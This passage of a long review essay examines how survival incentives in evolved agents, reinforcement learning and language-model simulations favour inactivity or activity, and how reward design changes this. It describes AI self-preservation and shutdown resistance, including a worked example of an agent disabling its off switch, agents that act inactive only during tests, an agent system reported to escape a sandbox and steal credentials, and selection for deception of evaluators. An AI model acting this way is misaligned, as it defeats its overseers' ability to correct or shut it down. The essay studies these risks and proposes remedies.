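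In simulations with 100 robots that needed no energy, the evolved programs avoided obstacles but explored little. When the experimenters made food necessary, limited movement was no longer successful, and programs evolved that sent the robots on long journeys, which kept them from getting stuck in areas without food.

The same experimenters also tried an arena with a landmark that supplied no energy or other direct benefit. In most runs, the robots gathered close to it, because a shared meeting place made it easier to pass on programs. A robot standing still in this crowd might look idle to someone who wanted it to explore, but it was well placed to reproduce. Robots that had met no other robots also stood still, because they had received no program to run.

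Bredeche and colleagues describe work by Steyven and colleagues in which changing the availability and value of energy led to a range of behaviours. Bredeche and colleagues also warn that a task can conflict with what the environment favours, for example if the task is risky or uses resources that the robots need to survive.

### Idleness in studies from 2026

Two studies from 2026 let agents do nothing but did not report how often agents did so. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) placed 512 agents on a grid where each could move, release a chemical or idle. Over the first 2,000 of 10,000 generations, Sharma gradually removed a score based on how fast agents acquired energy. In seven of 12 runs, evolution remained active afterwards.

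"Active" here refers to genetic change that persists for more than 500 generations, so a population of idle agents could count as active. In a later version, Sharma measured the entropy of the agents' actions, which is zero if they always do the same thing. It was 0.301 for the evolved agents and 0.073 for a simpler baseline. If those figures describe the overall mix of actions, the most common action made up at least 74% of the total for the evolved agents and 93% for the baseline. The agents were repetitive, but whether they mostly idled or mostly moved cannot be determined from the entropy.

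Sharma also reports that letting agents change their environment by releasing a chemical did not lead to more complex behaviour. In 20 runs of 50,000 generations each, agents either released a real chemical or used the same energy to release nothing, and the complexity of their behaviour was identical in the two conditions.

Wang and colleagues simulated more than 5.6 million agents but analysed the policies of only 243. They left out agents that had died early or often missed the action that gained the most energy. They also left out any agent that chose the same action at least 90% of the time when given random inputs, which would exclude an agent that nearly always stayed put. This sample suited their purpose of translating neural networks into short formulas, but it cannot show how common idleness was.

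Wang and colleagues give an example formula describing an agent that lived for 434 steps. The agent almost always moved left, up or right towards the most grass, or down when its age exceeded all three grass readings. The formula includes no case in which the agent stays where it is. Wang and colleagues also had agents teach each other such formulas. The teaching affected how long populations lasted in a small world with a single permitted formula, but had no clear effect in a larger world with the full range of formulas.

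### When the score rewards saved energy

*Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (2026) scores fitness separately from survival. Agents start with 100 units of energy and lose 0.1 per step over a generation of 1,000 steps, plus another 0.1 whenever they move. A motionless agent would survive about the whole generation, while one that moved constantly without finding food would die after 500 steps. Fitness starts at zero, rises by 10 for each food item and falls by 10 for each poison item.

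The motionless agent would score nearly perfectly under selection for survival time, but its fitness here is zero. That is still higher than the fitness of an agent that eats more poison than food, so motionless agents could do fairly well early in evolution, before others have learned to tell food from poison.

In *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots, first for speed alone and then for both speed and remaining battery charge. In the second version, they looked for the best trade-offs, meaning robots that no other robot could beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

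The simulator counted only the energy used by moving joints. A body without joints could not move, so it finished with a full battery, which no robot could beat. Such bodies appeared among the best trade-offs in the final generation. The median robot was also much slower than when only speed counted, and only a few robots exceeded 7 centimetres per second, which Rebolledo and colleagues considered an acceptable speed.

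## When survival favours activity

In digital evolution, active agents often outcompeted inactive ones because they made more copies of themselves. According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, capable agents will gather resources, gain power and resist being switched off even if they don't copy themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

### Survival as a means to an end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a chess-playing robot that plans ahead has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if its designers gave it no goal of surviving, because it cannot play without power. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, which would help it win. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote Omohundro's conclusion that AI systems will have a strong drive to preserve themselves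 "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". The argument assumes an agent that has lasting goals, predicts the results of its actions and chooses the actions that serve its goals best. It does not assume that anyone selected the agent for survival.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent there could do on average across many possible reward functions. A small example shows why power and survival go together. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. If we draw the reward of each of the four final states at random from the same distribution, shutting down has the highest reward a quarter of the time, so a patient agent will stay on for three quarters of the reward functions.

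The theorems assume that the agent follows the best possible policy in an environment with a finite number of states, and that staying on offers at least the same kinds of options as shutting down. They count reward functions but don't show which ones training is likely to produce. A survival bonus is one such function. In the example, it would give no reward for shutting down and the same positive reward in each of the other three states. The agent would always stay on but would have no preference among those three states, even if one consisted of sitting still.

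The two predictions therefore conflict less than they seem to. An agent that wants to play chess gains nothing from a long life in which it never plays, so it has a reason to act even when acting is risky. An agent rewarded only for survival should also avoid shutdown, but it should gather resources or power only if having them lowers its hazard enough to outweigh the risk of getting them.

### Fifty dangerous steps

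How much activity must reduce later hazard to be worthwhile depends on how long the agent has to benefit. Suppose an agent can either rest at a hazard of 0.001 per step, or work for 50 steps at a hazard of 0.01 per step, perhaps building a shelter, and then rest at a hazard of 0.0005 per step for as long as it lives.

The worker has about a 60% chance of surviving the 50 steps, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. It lives through 39.5 of them on average, and if it survives all 50, it lives for another 2,000 on average. Its average lifetime is therefore 39.5 + 0.605 × 2,000, or about 1,250 steps, compared with 1,000 for an agent that only rests. With a time limit, the agent that only rests can have the longer average lifetime.

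| Time limit | Average steps if the agent only rests | Average steps if it works first |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 394 | 283 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 497 |
| 2,750 | 936 | 936 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 1,148 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,250 |

The worker is more likely than the rester to be alive at any step after about the 955th. But so many workers die early that the average number of steps they have lived does not catch up with the resters' until about step 2,750. Discounting also favours resting, because it gives more weight to the early steps, when workers are less likely to be alive. At a discount factor of 0.99, resting is worth 91 and working first is worth about 67. Working first is better only when the discount factor is above roughly 0.9997.

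A patient agent chooses whatever gives it the lower hazard in the long run. Patience therefore leads it to work in this model, even though it led to rest in the earlier one, where acting earned a task reward.

The gain in safety must also be large and lasting. With no time limit, the 50 steps of work are worthwhile only if they reduce the later hazard to below about 0.00063. If the shelter eventually collapses and building another takes 50 more dangerous steps, the work is worthwhile only if the shelter stands for at least about 1,770 steps.

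Even when work helps the agent survive, it does not stay busy. Once the shelter is finished, its best policy is to rest, so on average it spends only about 3% of its life working. The surprise-minimising agents in the haunted house behaved similarly when they crossed dangerous rooms to reach a safe one. Selection for survival favours continual activity only if staying safe requires continual effort, as when an agent has to find food or keep a pole balanced.

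The same calculation applies to an off switch. Suppose half of the resting hazard of 0.001 is the chance that someone switches the agent off. If the agent can disable the switch by taking 50 steps at a hazard of 0.01, it faces the same choice as in the example. An agent selected for survival over a long enough period would disable the switch and go back to resting, so low activity for most of its life would not mean that it accepted human control.

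### Hurrying towards a goal

Some research uses "survival" in a sense that reverses the incentive. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, which need not be a death. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses survival analysis to train simulated robots to reach goals. The event is arrival at the goal, so a robot "survives" until it arrives.

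In the original form of the method, the value of an action is

value = −[P(not arrived after step 0) + γ P(not arrived after step 1) + γ² P(not arrived after step 2) + …].

Apart from the discount factor, this resembles the negative of the sum that gives an agent's average episode length. A robot that maximises this negative sum tries to end its "survival" as soon as possible, just as the grid-world agent hurried to an exit when every step had a negative reward.

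The robots moved too fast. A simulated humanoid threw itself at the target at full speed and fell over when it got there. Increasing its neural network from 4 layers to 32 raised the share of episodes in which it reached the target from under 40% to 100%, but it spent almost no time there with either network. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target hit the cube so hard that it slid past. A four-legged robot also overshot, but it could turn round and come back, and it spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps in an episode at the target.

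Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues corrected this by requiring the robot to match the goal for several consecutive steps, so passing through it no longer counted as arrival. With a 32-step requirement, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 steps at the goal. With a 20-step requirement, the arm pushed the cube to the target and left it there.

They also prove a lower limit on the average time a robot spends at its goal:

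time at goal ≥ (1 − p) × (episode length − average arrival time).

Here, arrival means completing the required stay, and p is the highest probability, at any later step, that the robot is outside the goal. If a robot arrives after 200 of 1,000 steps on average and p is 0.43, it spends at least 0.57 × 800 = 456 steps at the goal.

As the required stay grew longer, p fell much sooner for the arm than for the humanoid. A requirement of 4 steps lowered p to about 0.30 for the arm, because a cube stays where it is if nothing touches it. For the humanoid, p was still close to 1 at 8 steps and about 0.43 at 32, because standing upright takes constant correction. In both tasks, the corrected objective favours moving until the goal is reached and as little as possible afterwards, though the humanoid still has to move a lot to stay upright.

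### Language models short of energy

Language models have learned about survival from people, unlike the agents in the shelter example and the robots. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying in place used 1 and sending a message used 1. An agent gained 50 units by stepping onto an energy source and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

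To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They ran this with eight models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The other five | 0% | 0% |

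Masumori and Ikegami describe aggression as a feature of larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4, which they also call larger, never attacked. Only GPT-4o attacked in more than 80% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. Its rate fell to one in six when the instructions mentioned a game, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

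Under the energy rules, an agent with 20 units would last about 10 steps if it moved at every step, and about 20 if it stayed still and sent no messages. The best policy for an agent selected for survival time was to kill the other agent at the start and then do nothing, which would let it last about 40 steps.

Masumori and Ikegami do not report how often agents saved energy by staying still. In many trials, the two agents kept searching together for nonexistent food until both died, instead of conserving energy. One agent reasoned that staying still would only use up more of its energy and that attacking might be its best option. Without food, it would eventually have died even if it rested, but moving used up its energy faster.

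The clearest case of rest came when energy was plentiful. In a larger simulation, agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. GPT-4.1-mini agents gathered near the richest patches and stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. GPT-4o agents in the same conditions kept exploring. An animal with full reserves also gains little from foraging, so the GPT-4.1-mini agents' behaviour resembles good energy management, although nobody had trained the model to do this.

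In another test, threat produced something closer to inactivity. Masumori and Ikegami told single agents to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o always followed the instruction and advanced 14 squares. When the route crossed poison that the instructions called deadly, it complied in a third of trials, advanced 1.3 squares on average and spent 11 steps hesitating near the edge. GPT-4.1-mini behaved similarly, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro went into the poison every time. An agent avoiding death can therefore attack in one situation and hold back in another, and the more capable models did not consistently put survival first.

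Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. That explanation fits the effect of mentioning a game, since people write differently about games and real emergencies. It also makes the study weak evidence about selection for survival time, because these models were trained to predict text and then to be helpful, and no one selected them for how long they lasted. Masumori and Ikegami also note that people have observed AI systems resisting shutdown, but this too could come from imitation, or from a system trying to finish its task.

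### Does natural selection act on AI systems?

Selection could still act on AI systems outside any single training run, as companies copy some systems and abandon others. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this will favour selfish systems. In Boudry and Friederich's summary of the argument, AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems, they vary in success, and developers reuse features of the successful ones in later systems. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, so competition should eventually produce AI systems that preserve themselves and seek dominance.

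Selection for survival could favour active systems even if they have no ambitions of their own. A company will probably keep a program that its daily operations depend on for longer than one it can easily do without. But selection for persistence may also favour passive systems. A forgotten program that uses almost no computing power could outlast a busy one because no one has a reason to remove it.

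Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet many breeds are obedient and gentle because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare current AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. They expect selfishness to evolve if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

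Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment and people have less control. Müller and colleagues think AI systems that can evolve may appear soon, and that self-copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

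They are also less confident that breeding keeps AI systems under control. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, traits that don't help either escape, whereas developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any measure that stops most but not all copies from reproducing selects most strongly for whatever lets the rest escape. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

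Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that ability and a wish to escape are different traits. Chess programs have improved for decades and now beat every human player, but they are no harder to control. He also argues that selection by many developers with different aims need not be blind, since thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims bred today's domestic breeds. When an AI company finds deceptive behaviour, it usually retrains the model, so deception tends to make a system less successful.

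That last point depends on the company noticing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will have to judge complicated systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. A mathematical model by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supports part of their concern. It assumes that AI systems design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system receives for this. If a system can gain computing power by deceiving its evaluators as well as through real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. People control reproduction throughout the model, so their control does not by itself prevent deception. Harris suggests that judging systems by an objective task instead of human opinion could reduce the problem.

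Harris's model also shows why selection need not favour the program that does best at first. Suppose one program receives enough computing power for three successors, each of which produces one successor in every later generation. A second program has only one successor, but that successor and its descendants each produce two. After two generations, the first program has three descendants and the second has two. After three generations, the second has four and stays ahead from then on. A program that never produces a successor has a fitness of zero in this model, however long it runs, so permanent inactivity cannot spread.

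Both sides of the dispute therefore describe processes that should remove most permanently idle systems. Breeders discard systems that do nothing useful, and in the wild, systems that copied themselves would soon outnumber those that did not. But temporary dormancy might help if defenders ever had to hunt down AI systems that copied themselves across the internet. Copies that lay idle during the search might survive it, as dormant persister cells can survive an antibiotic. This is an inference from biology that nobody has yet tested on AI systems.

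The remaining disagreement is mainly about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting, and of others exploiting security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They do not regard this as evolution yet, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry accepts that self-replicating systems will probably escape or be released at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. Like Müller and colleagues, he thinks people should keep AI systems from reproducing on their own.

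### Is an inactive agent a safe one?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models have no drives of their own and will "just sit there" if nobody asks them anything. He supports this with a point from the researcher Eric Drexler, that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training methods, while whole systems do not have to struggle to survive. The model is idle because nothing runs until someone sends a request, rather than because resting has helped it to last, which is the reason given in the survival argument.

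We can also infer little about what a system does during a task from its idleness between requests. A reader of Boudry's essay gave the example of a system of agents running on OpenAI models that escaped from an isolated test environment, stole credentials and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader argued that such a system doesn't need malice, only great skill at pursuing whatever it is optimising. It also doesn't need a survival instinct.

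An agent that stays inactive can still cause harm by neglecting its work. If a program that controls a drainage pump learns that it lasts longest when it leaves the pump alone, its long survival may make it look successful until the building floods. The risk is greatest when people rely on the agent and judge it by whether it is still running.

Inactivity may also be temporary. A dormant agent that responds to cues will stay still while conditions are bad, so a test under those conditions will show only inactivity. The digital organisms that "played dead" during an experimenter's test show that removing active agents can select for agents that are inactive only during tests.

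Low reserves may also trigger activity, as when a resting animal has to go out and forage. But they do not always make an agent more active or more willing to take risks. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show that the effect depends on how much time is left. Their agents maximise total reward, but rewards also change a budget, and an agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero.

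In the main example, the budget is a user's patience with an AI assistant. The assistant can ask vaguely for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column of the table assumes the user has 10 points of patience left and only one answer remains.

| Response | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
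| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the highest average reward, and an assistant with a large budget chooses it. With 10 points and one answer left, the assistant gambles on the detailed answer, because it can lose no more than the 10 points it has. If the conversation may go on for a long time, losing the user would also mean losing all later rewards, so the assistant keeps asking for more detail until it has built up enough patience to take a risk. In the calculations by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the assistant switches from gambling to caution when the planned conversation grows from 100 rounds to 200.

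Asking for more detail is close to inactivity, since it keeps the conversation going but does little for the user. A cautious assistant that does this could start to gamble simply because the conversation was about to end. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 points to 1,000 would not prevent this. The last column of the table would stay the same, because the assistant would still lose only 10 points and the user would bear the rest of the harm.

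## Changing the objective so that inactivity no longer pays

Survival pressure favours an idle agent only if the objective rewards time alive, resting is safer than acting, and the agent can keep resting. A designer can change any of these conditions. Removing or shrinking the survival bonus addresses the first. This got some simulated robots walking but taught another to fall forward. Each of the other remedies also removes a reason to rest but may create a reason for some other unwanted behaviour.

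### Charging for time

A step penalty reverses the survival bonus, so the agent loses a fixed amount on every step until the episode ends. At −0.1 per step, it loses 10 points over 100 steps and none if it ends the episode at once.

The penalty is the same whether the agent rests or works. It discourages rest only because resting delays the end of the episode, so it suits tasks that an agent can finish. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 5 points and ends the episode. An agent that goes straight to the goal nets 2 points if the goal is 30 steps away, but −1 if it is 60 steps away. In the second case, the best policy is to end the episode immediately in some other way, perhaps by driving off a ledge. The grid-world agent did the same when it hurried to the bad exit.

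An unskilled agent may drive off the ledge even when the goal is worth reaching. If it needs 200 steps to find a goal that a skilled agent reaches in 30, its total reward is −15, whereas driving off the ledge after five steps gives −0.5. The designer can discourage this by adding a penalty for failure. With a limit of 1,000 steps, waiting until the end gives −100, so a failure penalty of 100 is enough to make the ledge no better than waiting. But a penalty of 1,000 would again favor inactivity, because an agent that failed in more than about one attempt in ten would do better to sit still until the limit.

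### Making the resting state fatal

Many designers end the episode when the agent enters a state that looks like giving up, so that resting is no longer the safer option. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka et al., 2019) examines how such a rule changes what a learning algorithm finds.

Hämäläinen and colleagues' simplest example was a pendulum that a motor had to hold upright. The penalty at each step was the square of the pendulum's angle from upright plus the square of the motor's torque. The policy had a single parameter, θ, and set the torque to θ times the angle, so they could plot the penalty for every policy on one curve. The best policy had θ near −0.1, which pushed the pendulum back towards upright. The curve had a second dip near θ = 0, where the motor did almost nothing and the pendulum hung down. The more heavily they weighted effort, the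 closer this idle policy came to the best one. They compare it to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground because its designer penalized effort too heavily.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). The pendulum could no longer hang down, but a new false optimum appeared near θ = 0.5. This policy pushed the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning, which ended the episode quickly and stopped the negative rewards. A bonus for each step before termination, or a penalty for terminating, corrected this. They think researchers have given too little attention to the danger of combining early termination with negative rewards.

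They suggest turning each cost c into a reward e^(−c), which lies between 0 and 1. The agent then never gains by ending an episode early, and the designer does not have to choose the size of a bonus. However, the conversion slowed learning in their pendulum tests, and it still needs the termination rule. Without that rule, and with equal weights, a pendulum hanging motionless with its motor off would earn about 1 point per step, half the maximum, because it would still collect the full reward for saving effort.

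Staying upright is the whole task for the pendulum, but a walking robot can stay upright without making progress. In the humanoid task that Hämäläinen and colleagues tested, the episode ended when anything but the feet touched the ground, so the robot could not lie down without ending the episode, but it could stand still.

### Ending the episode when progress stops

A designer can also end the episode when the agent stands still, for example after 100 steps without progress. The Humanoid that stood still for a bonus of 5 points per step could then collect only 500 points instead of 5,000. The best walker in that study would match this total in about 43 steps instead of 431. A robot still learning to walk would therefore risk far fewer points by trying.

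Under the rule, a clock counts down while the agent rests and resets only when the agent makes progress. If the clock reaches zero, the agent dies. An animal's energy reserve works the same way if food refills it completely, so the same prediction applies. An agent selected for survival should do the least that resets the clock, such as shuffling forward a metre every 99 steps. If the program measures distance travelled instead of distance from the start, pacing back and forth is enough.

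The clock also kills agents that have a good reason to wait, so its limit has to be longer than the longest useful pause. If the rewards are negative, an agent can escape further penalties by standing still until the clock kills it. With a limit of 100 steps and a reward of −0.1 per step, an agent that does this loses only 10 points.

### Adding running costs

Accounting for an agent's energy use can encourage or discourage rest, depending on where the designer includes it. Subtracting effort from the reward makes rest more attractive, as in the pendulum example. An energy store that drains even during rest has the opposite effect, because it makes inactivity harder to sustain. In the earlier foraging model, the more energy an agent burned at rest, the more often it had to forage.

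But this only makes the agent feed. A cleaning robot that had to visit a charger every few minutes would be busy without cleaning any more. The designer could let only the intended task refill the energy store, as in the experiment where language models earned energy by answering exam questions. The agent would then have a reason to work, but it would also have a reason to repeat the easiest job that supplies energy and to stop when the store is full.

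### Rewards learned from demonstrations

A designer may reward survival without knowing it. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward function. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action in a given situation came from the expert rather than the agent. The reward can be calculated with any of several formulas that increase with D, so the agent gains by behaving like the expert.

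| Estimated probability D | Positive reward, −log(1 − D) | Negative reward, log D | Neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank actions in the same order, but they differ in how a living agent's reward compares with the zero it receives after the episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. With the positive formula, this gave a simulated one-legged hopper a reward of 0.69 on every step, whatever it did. The hopper still scored around 1,000 on the real task, about a third of the expert's score, and beat a hopper trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The standard version of the task gives 1 point per step for staying up, for at most 1,000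 steps, so a hopper could get about that score by standing still.

The positive formula can also make an agent delay finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes to the second state, returns to the first, goes to the second again and then enters the goal. The discriminator gives almost no reward for the step back, since the expert never takes it. It gives 0.69 for each step from the first state to the second, and 1.10 for the final step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The detour's total would be lower only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the final step.

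An agent does even better if it never finishes. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagine a perfect discriminator that gives 1 for an expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can collect 1 and stop, or it can keep moving without ever reaching the goal, by alternating between a wrong action and a right one. The second choice has a discounted return of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.618 and is about 50 when γ is 0.99.

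Negative rewards have the opposite bias. In one of the small grid worlds that Jena and colleagues tested, the agent had to open a red door, but the episode ended when it opened any of four doors. With a constant negative reward, the agent went to the nearest door, which was red about a quarter of the time.

### Paying the same after the end

These biases come from counting reward as zero after an episode ends. If an agent instead receives a reward of 1 on every step, including the steps after the episode ends, its discounted total at a discount factor of 0.99 is 100, however long the episode lasts.

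| Steps before the end | Earned before the end | Earned after the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 100 |

The agent gains nothing by lasting longer or ending sooner, so the first premise fails and no opposite incentive replaces it. This requires the reward after the end to match the survival bonus exactly. If it were 0.9 instead of 1, lasting longer would again earn more, and if it were 1.1, ending sooner would. An exact match affects the choice of policy in the same way as removing the survival bonus, so the objective no longer helps an agent stay upright early in training.

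Discriminator-Actor-Critic, proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, learns the reward for ending an episode from the demonstrations. It adds an artificial final state, which an agent enters when its episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. If the experts finish their task, they reach this state, so the discriminator rewards it. If the experts never fall and only the learner's falls lead there, the discriminator gives the state a low reward.

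Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 recordings of people doing these tasks in virtual reality as demonstrations. With the uncorrected positive formula the arm failed completely, but with the learned final reward it quickly began to imitate the demonstrators. The algorithm also needed about a tenth as much practice as earlier ones on average, but that gain came mainly from reusing old experience.

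One final state cannot represent both success and failure. At γ = 0.99, a reward that repeats forever in the final state is worth 99 times its per-step size when the episode ends, so most of an agent's return can come from ending the episode by any route. Jena and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with bad endings as well as good ones. In two of them, the agent could open the wrong door or open two doors in the wrong order, and in a third it could step into lava. They also tested the neutral formula from the table above, which rewards actions that look like an expert's and penalises those that don't, so an agent that alternates between right and wrong actions gains nothing overall.

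| Reward | Reach a square | Fetch a key, then reach a square | Open the red door | Open two doors in order | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned final reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The figures are success rates over 60 test runs from three training runs. Agents trained with the positive reward almost never succeeded, and their episodes usually lasted until the time limit. The neutral reward did best, although its lead over the plain negative reward is only a few runs in some columns. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic that doesn't reuse old experience, so the comparison may understate how well the original performs.

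The neutral reward did much worse on simulated robots. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) scored imitators on a scale where 1 is the expert's level. With one common algorithm, the neutral reward scored about 0.01 on Ant and about zero on Hopper and Walker2D, while the positive reward matched or exceeded the expert on all three. Kostrikov and colleagues had already suggested that this could happen because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert. A reward that can be positive or negative is then mostly negative early in training, so the agent first learns to end its episodes.

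The results for HalfCheetah support this explanation. Its episodes end only at the time limit, so the agent cannot escape a penalty by falling, and the positive, negative and neutral rewards all scored about 1.1. Wang and Li conclude that a bias towards ending early is much more common than a bias towards survival. But only one of their six tasks, in which a two-legged robot walks to the end of a course, can end in success, so they had little chance to observe an agent that avoids finishing. Even in that task, the positive reward scored 0.97. The neutral reward also worked well there with a different learning algorithm, so the outcome does not depend on the formula alone.

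### Handling time limits correctly

An algorithm can treat a time limit as a real ending or as an interruption, and the right choice depends on why the limit exists. If a parcel has to arrive by step 1,000, nothing later counts, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. If the designer only wants to restart the simulation now and then, the limit is an interruption, and later rewards still count.

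Mistaking a time limit for a real ending can encourage idling. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step, is ten steps short of the limit, and cannot reach its goal in time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, if the algorithm treats the limit as a real ending, an agent that does nothing loses only about 1 more point. If the algorithm treats the limit as an interruption, the penalties continue past it, and an agent that does nothing forever loses 10 points. Only the second estimate gives the agent much reason to keep looking for the goal.

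With a survival bonus, the correction has the opposite effect and gives the agent more to lose by taking risks. Correct handling makes the agent respond to the rewards the designer intended, whichever behaviour they favour, so it doesn't remedy inactivity by itself. It doesn't prevent pointless activity either. In a task that really ends at the time limit, a walker that observes the remaining time may throw itself forward in the last few steps, because it no longer loses any reward by falling.

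Imitation learning must also distinguish time limits from real endings. Recordings of a good hopper usually stop at the time limit. If a program recorded those stops as real endings, the discriminator would learn that experts end up in the final state, and the learner would earn the same reward by falling. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this by adding the final state only after real endings.

### Comparing only episodes of equal length

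The remedies discussed so far change how much a longer episode is worth. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes agents that never compare episodes of different lengths. Its aim is to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown, but it also targets the premise that the objective rewards time alive.

Such an agent has preferences between many episodes of the same length and none between episodes of different lengths. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. An agent can rarely be certain how long it will last, so most of its choices are between options that could each lead to several lengths. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all the flavours in a shop equally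 will not bribe the seller to get one of them. The agent should therefore choose whichever option is better at every possible length.

Thornley's example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can resist an attempt to shut it down, but resisting takes time that it could have used to make one paperclip.

| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
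| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist. A length-neutral agent allows shutdown, because that is better by one paperclip in both columns.

The same comparison removes the advantage of rest in the earlier model with constant hazards, where a survival bonus of 1 made resting worth more as long as the task reward r was below 9. Over the same L steps, a resting agent receives L and an active one receives L(1 + r), so a length-neutral agent works for any r above zero, however dangerous the work is. This is also a flaw, because an agent that gives no weight to how long it lasts has no reason to give up reward for its own safety, or to stop work to recharge if a flat battery counts as an ending.

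Thornley extends the rule to cases where neither option is better at every length. The agent adds up an option's value at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or $3 one step later if it is still running. Earning $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits. This lets the agent make long-term investments. But it would also wait if it had a 99% chance of being shut down before the $3 arrived, even though waiting would then earn only 3 cents on average, compared with $1 now.

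### Training agents to be neutral about length

In the training method, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), the agent plays the same situation many times with no memory of which episode lengths it chose before. Its reward is its score as a fraction of the best score possible for the length it chose, multiplied by a factor that falls each time it repeats a length. Always choosing the longer episode therefore earns less and less reward, and the best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

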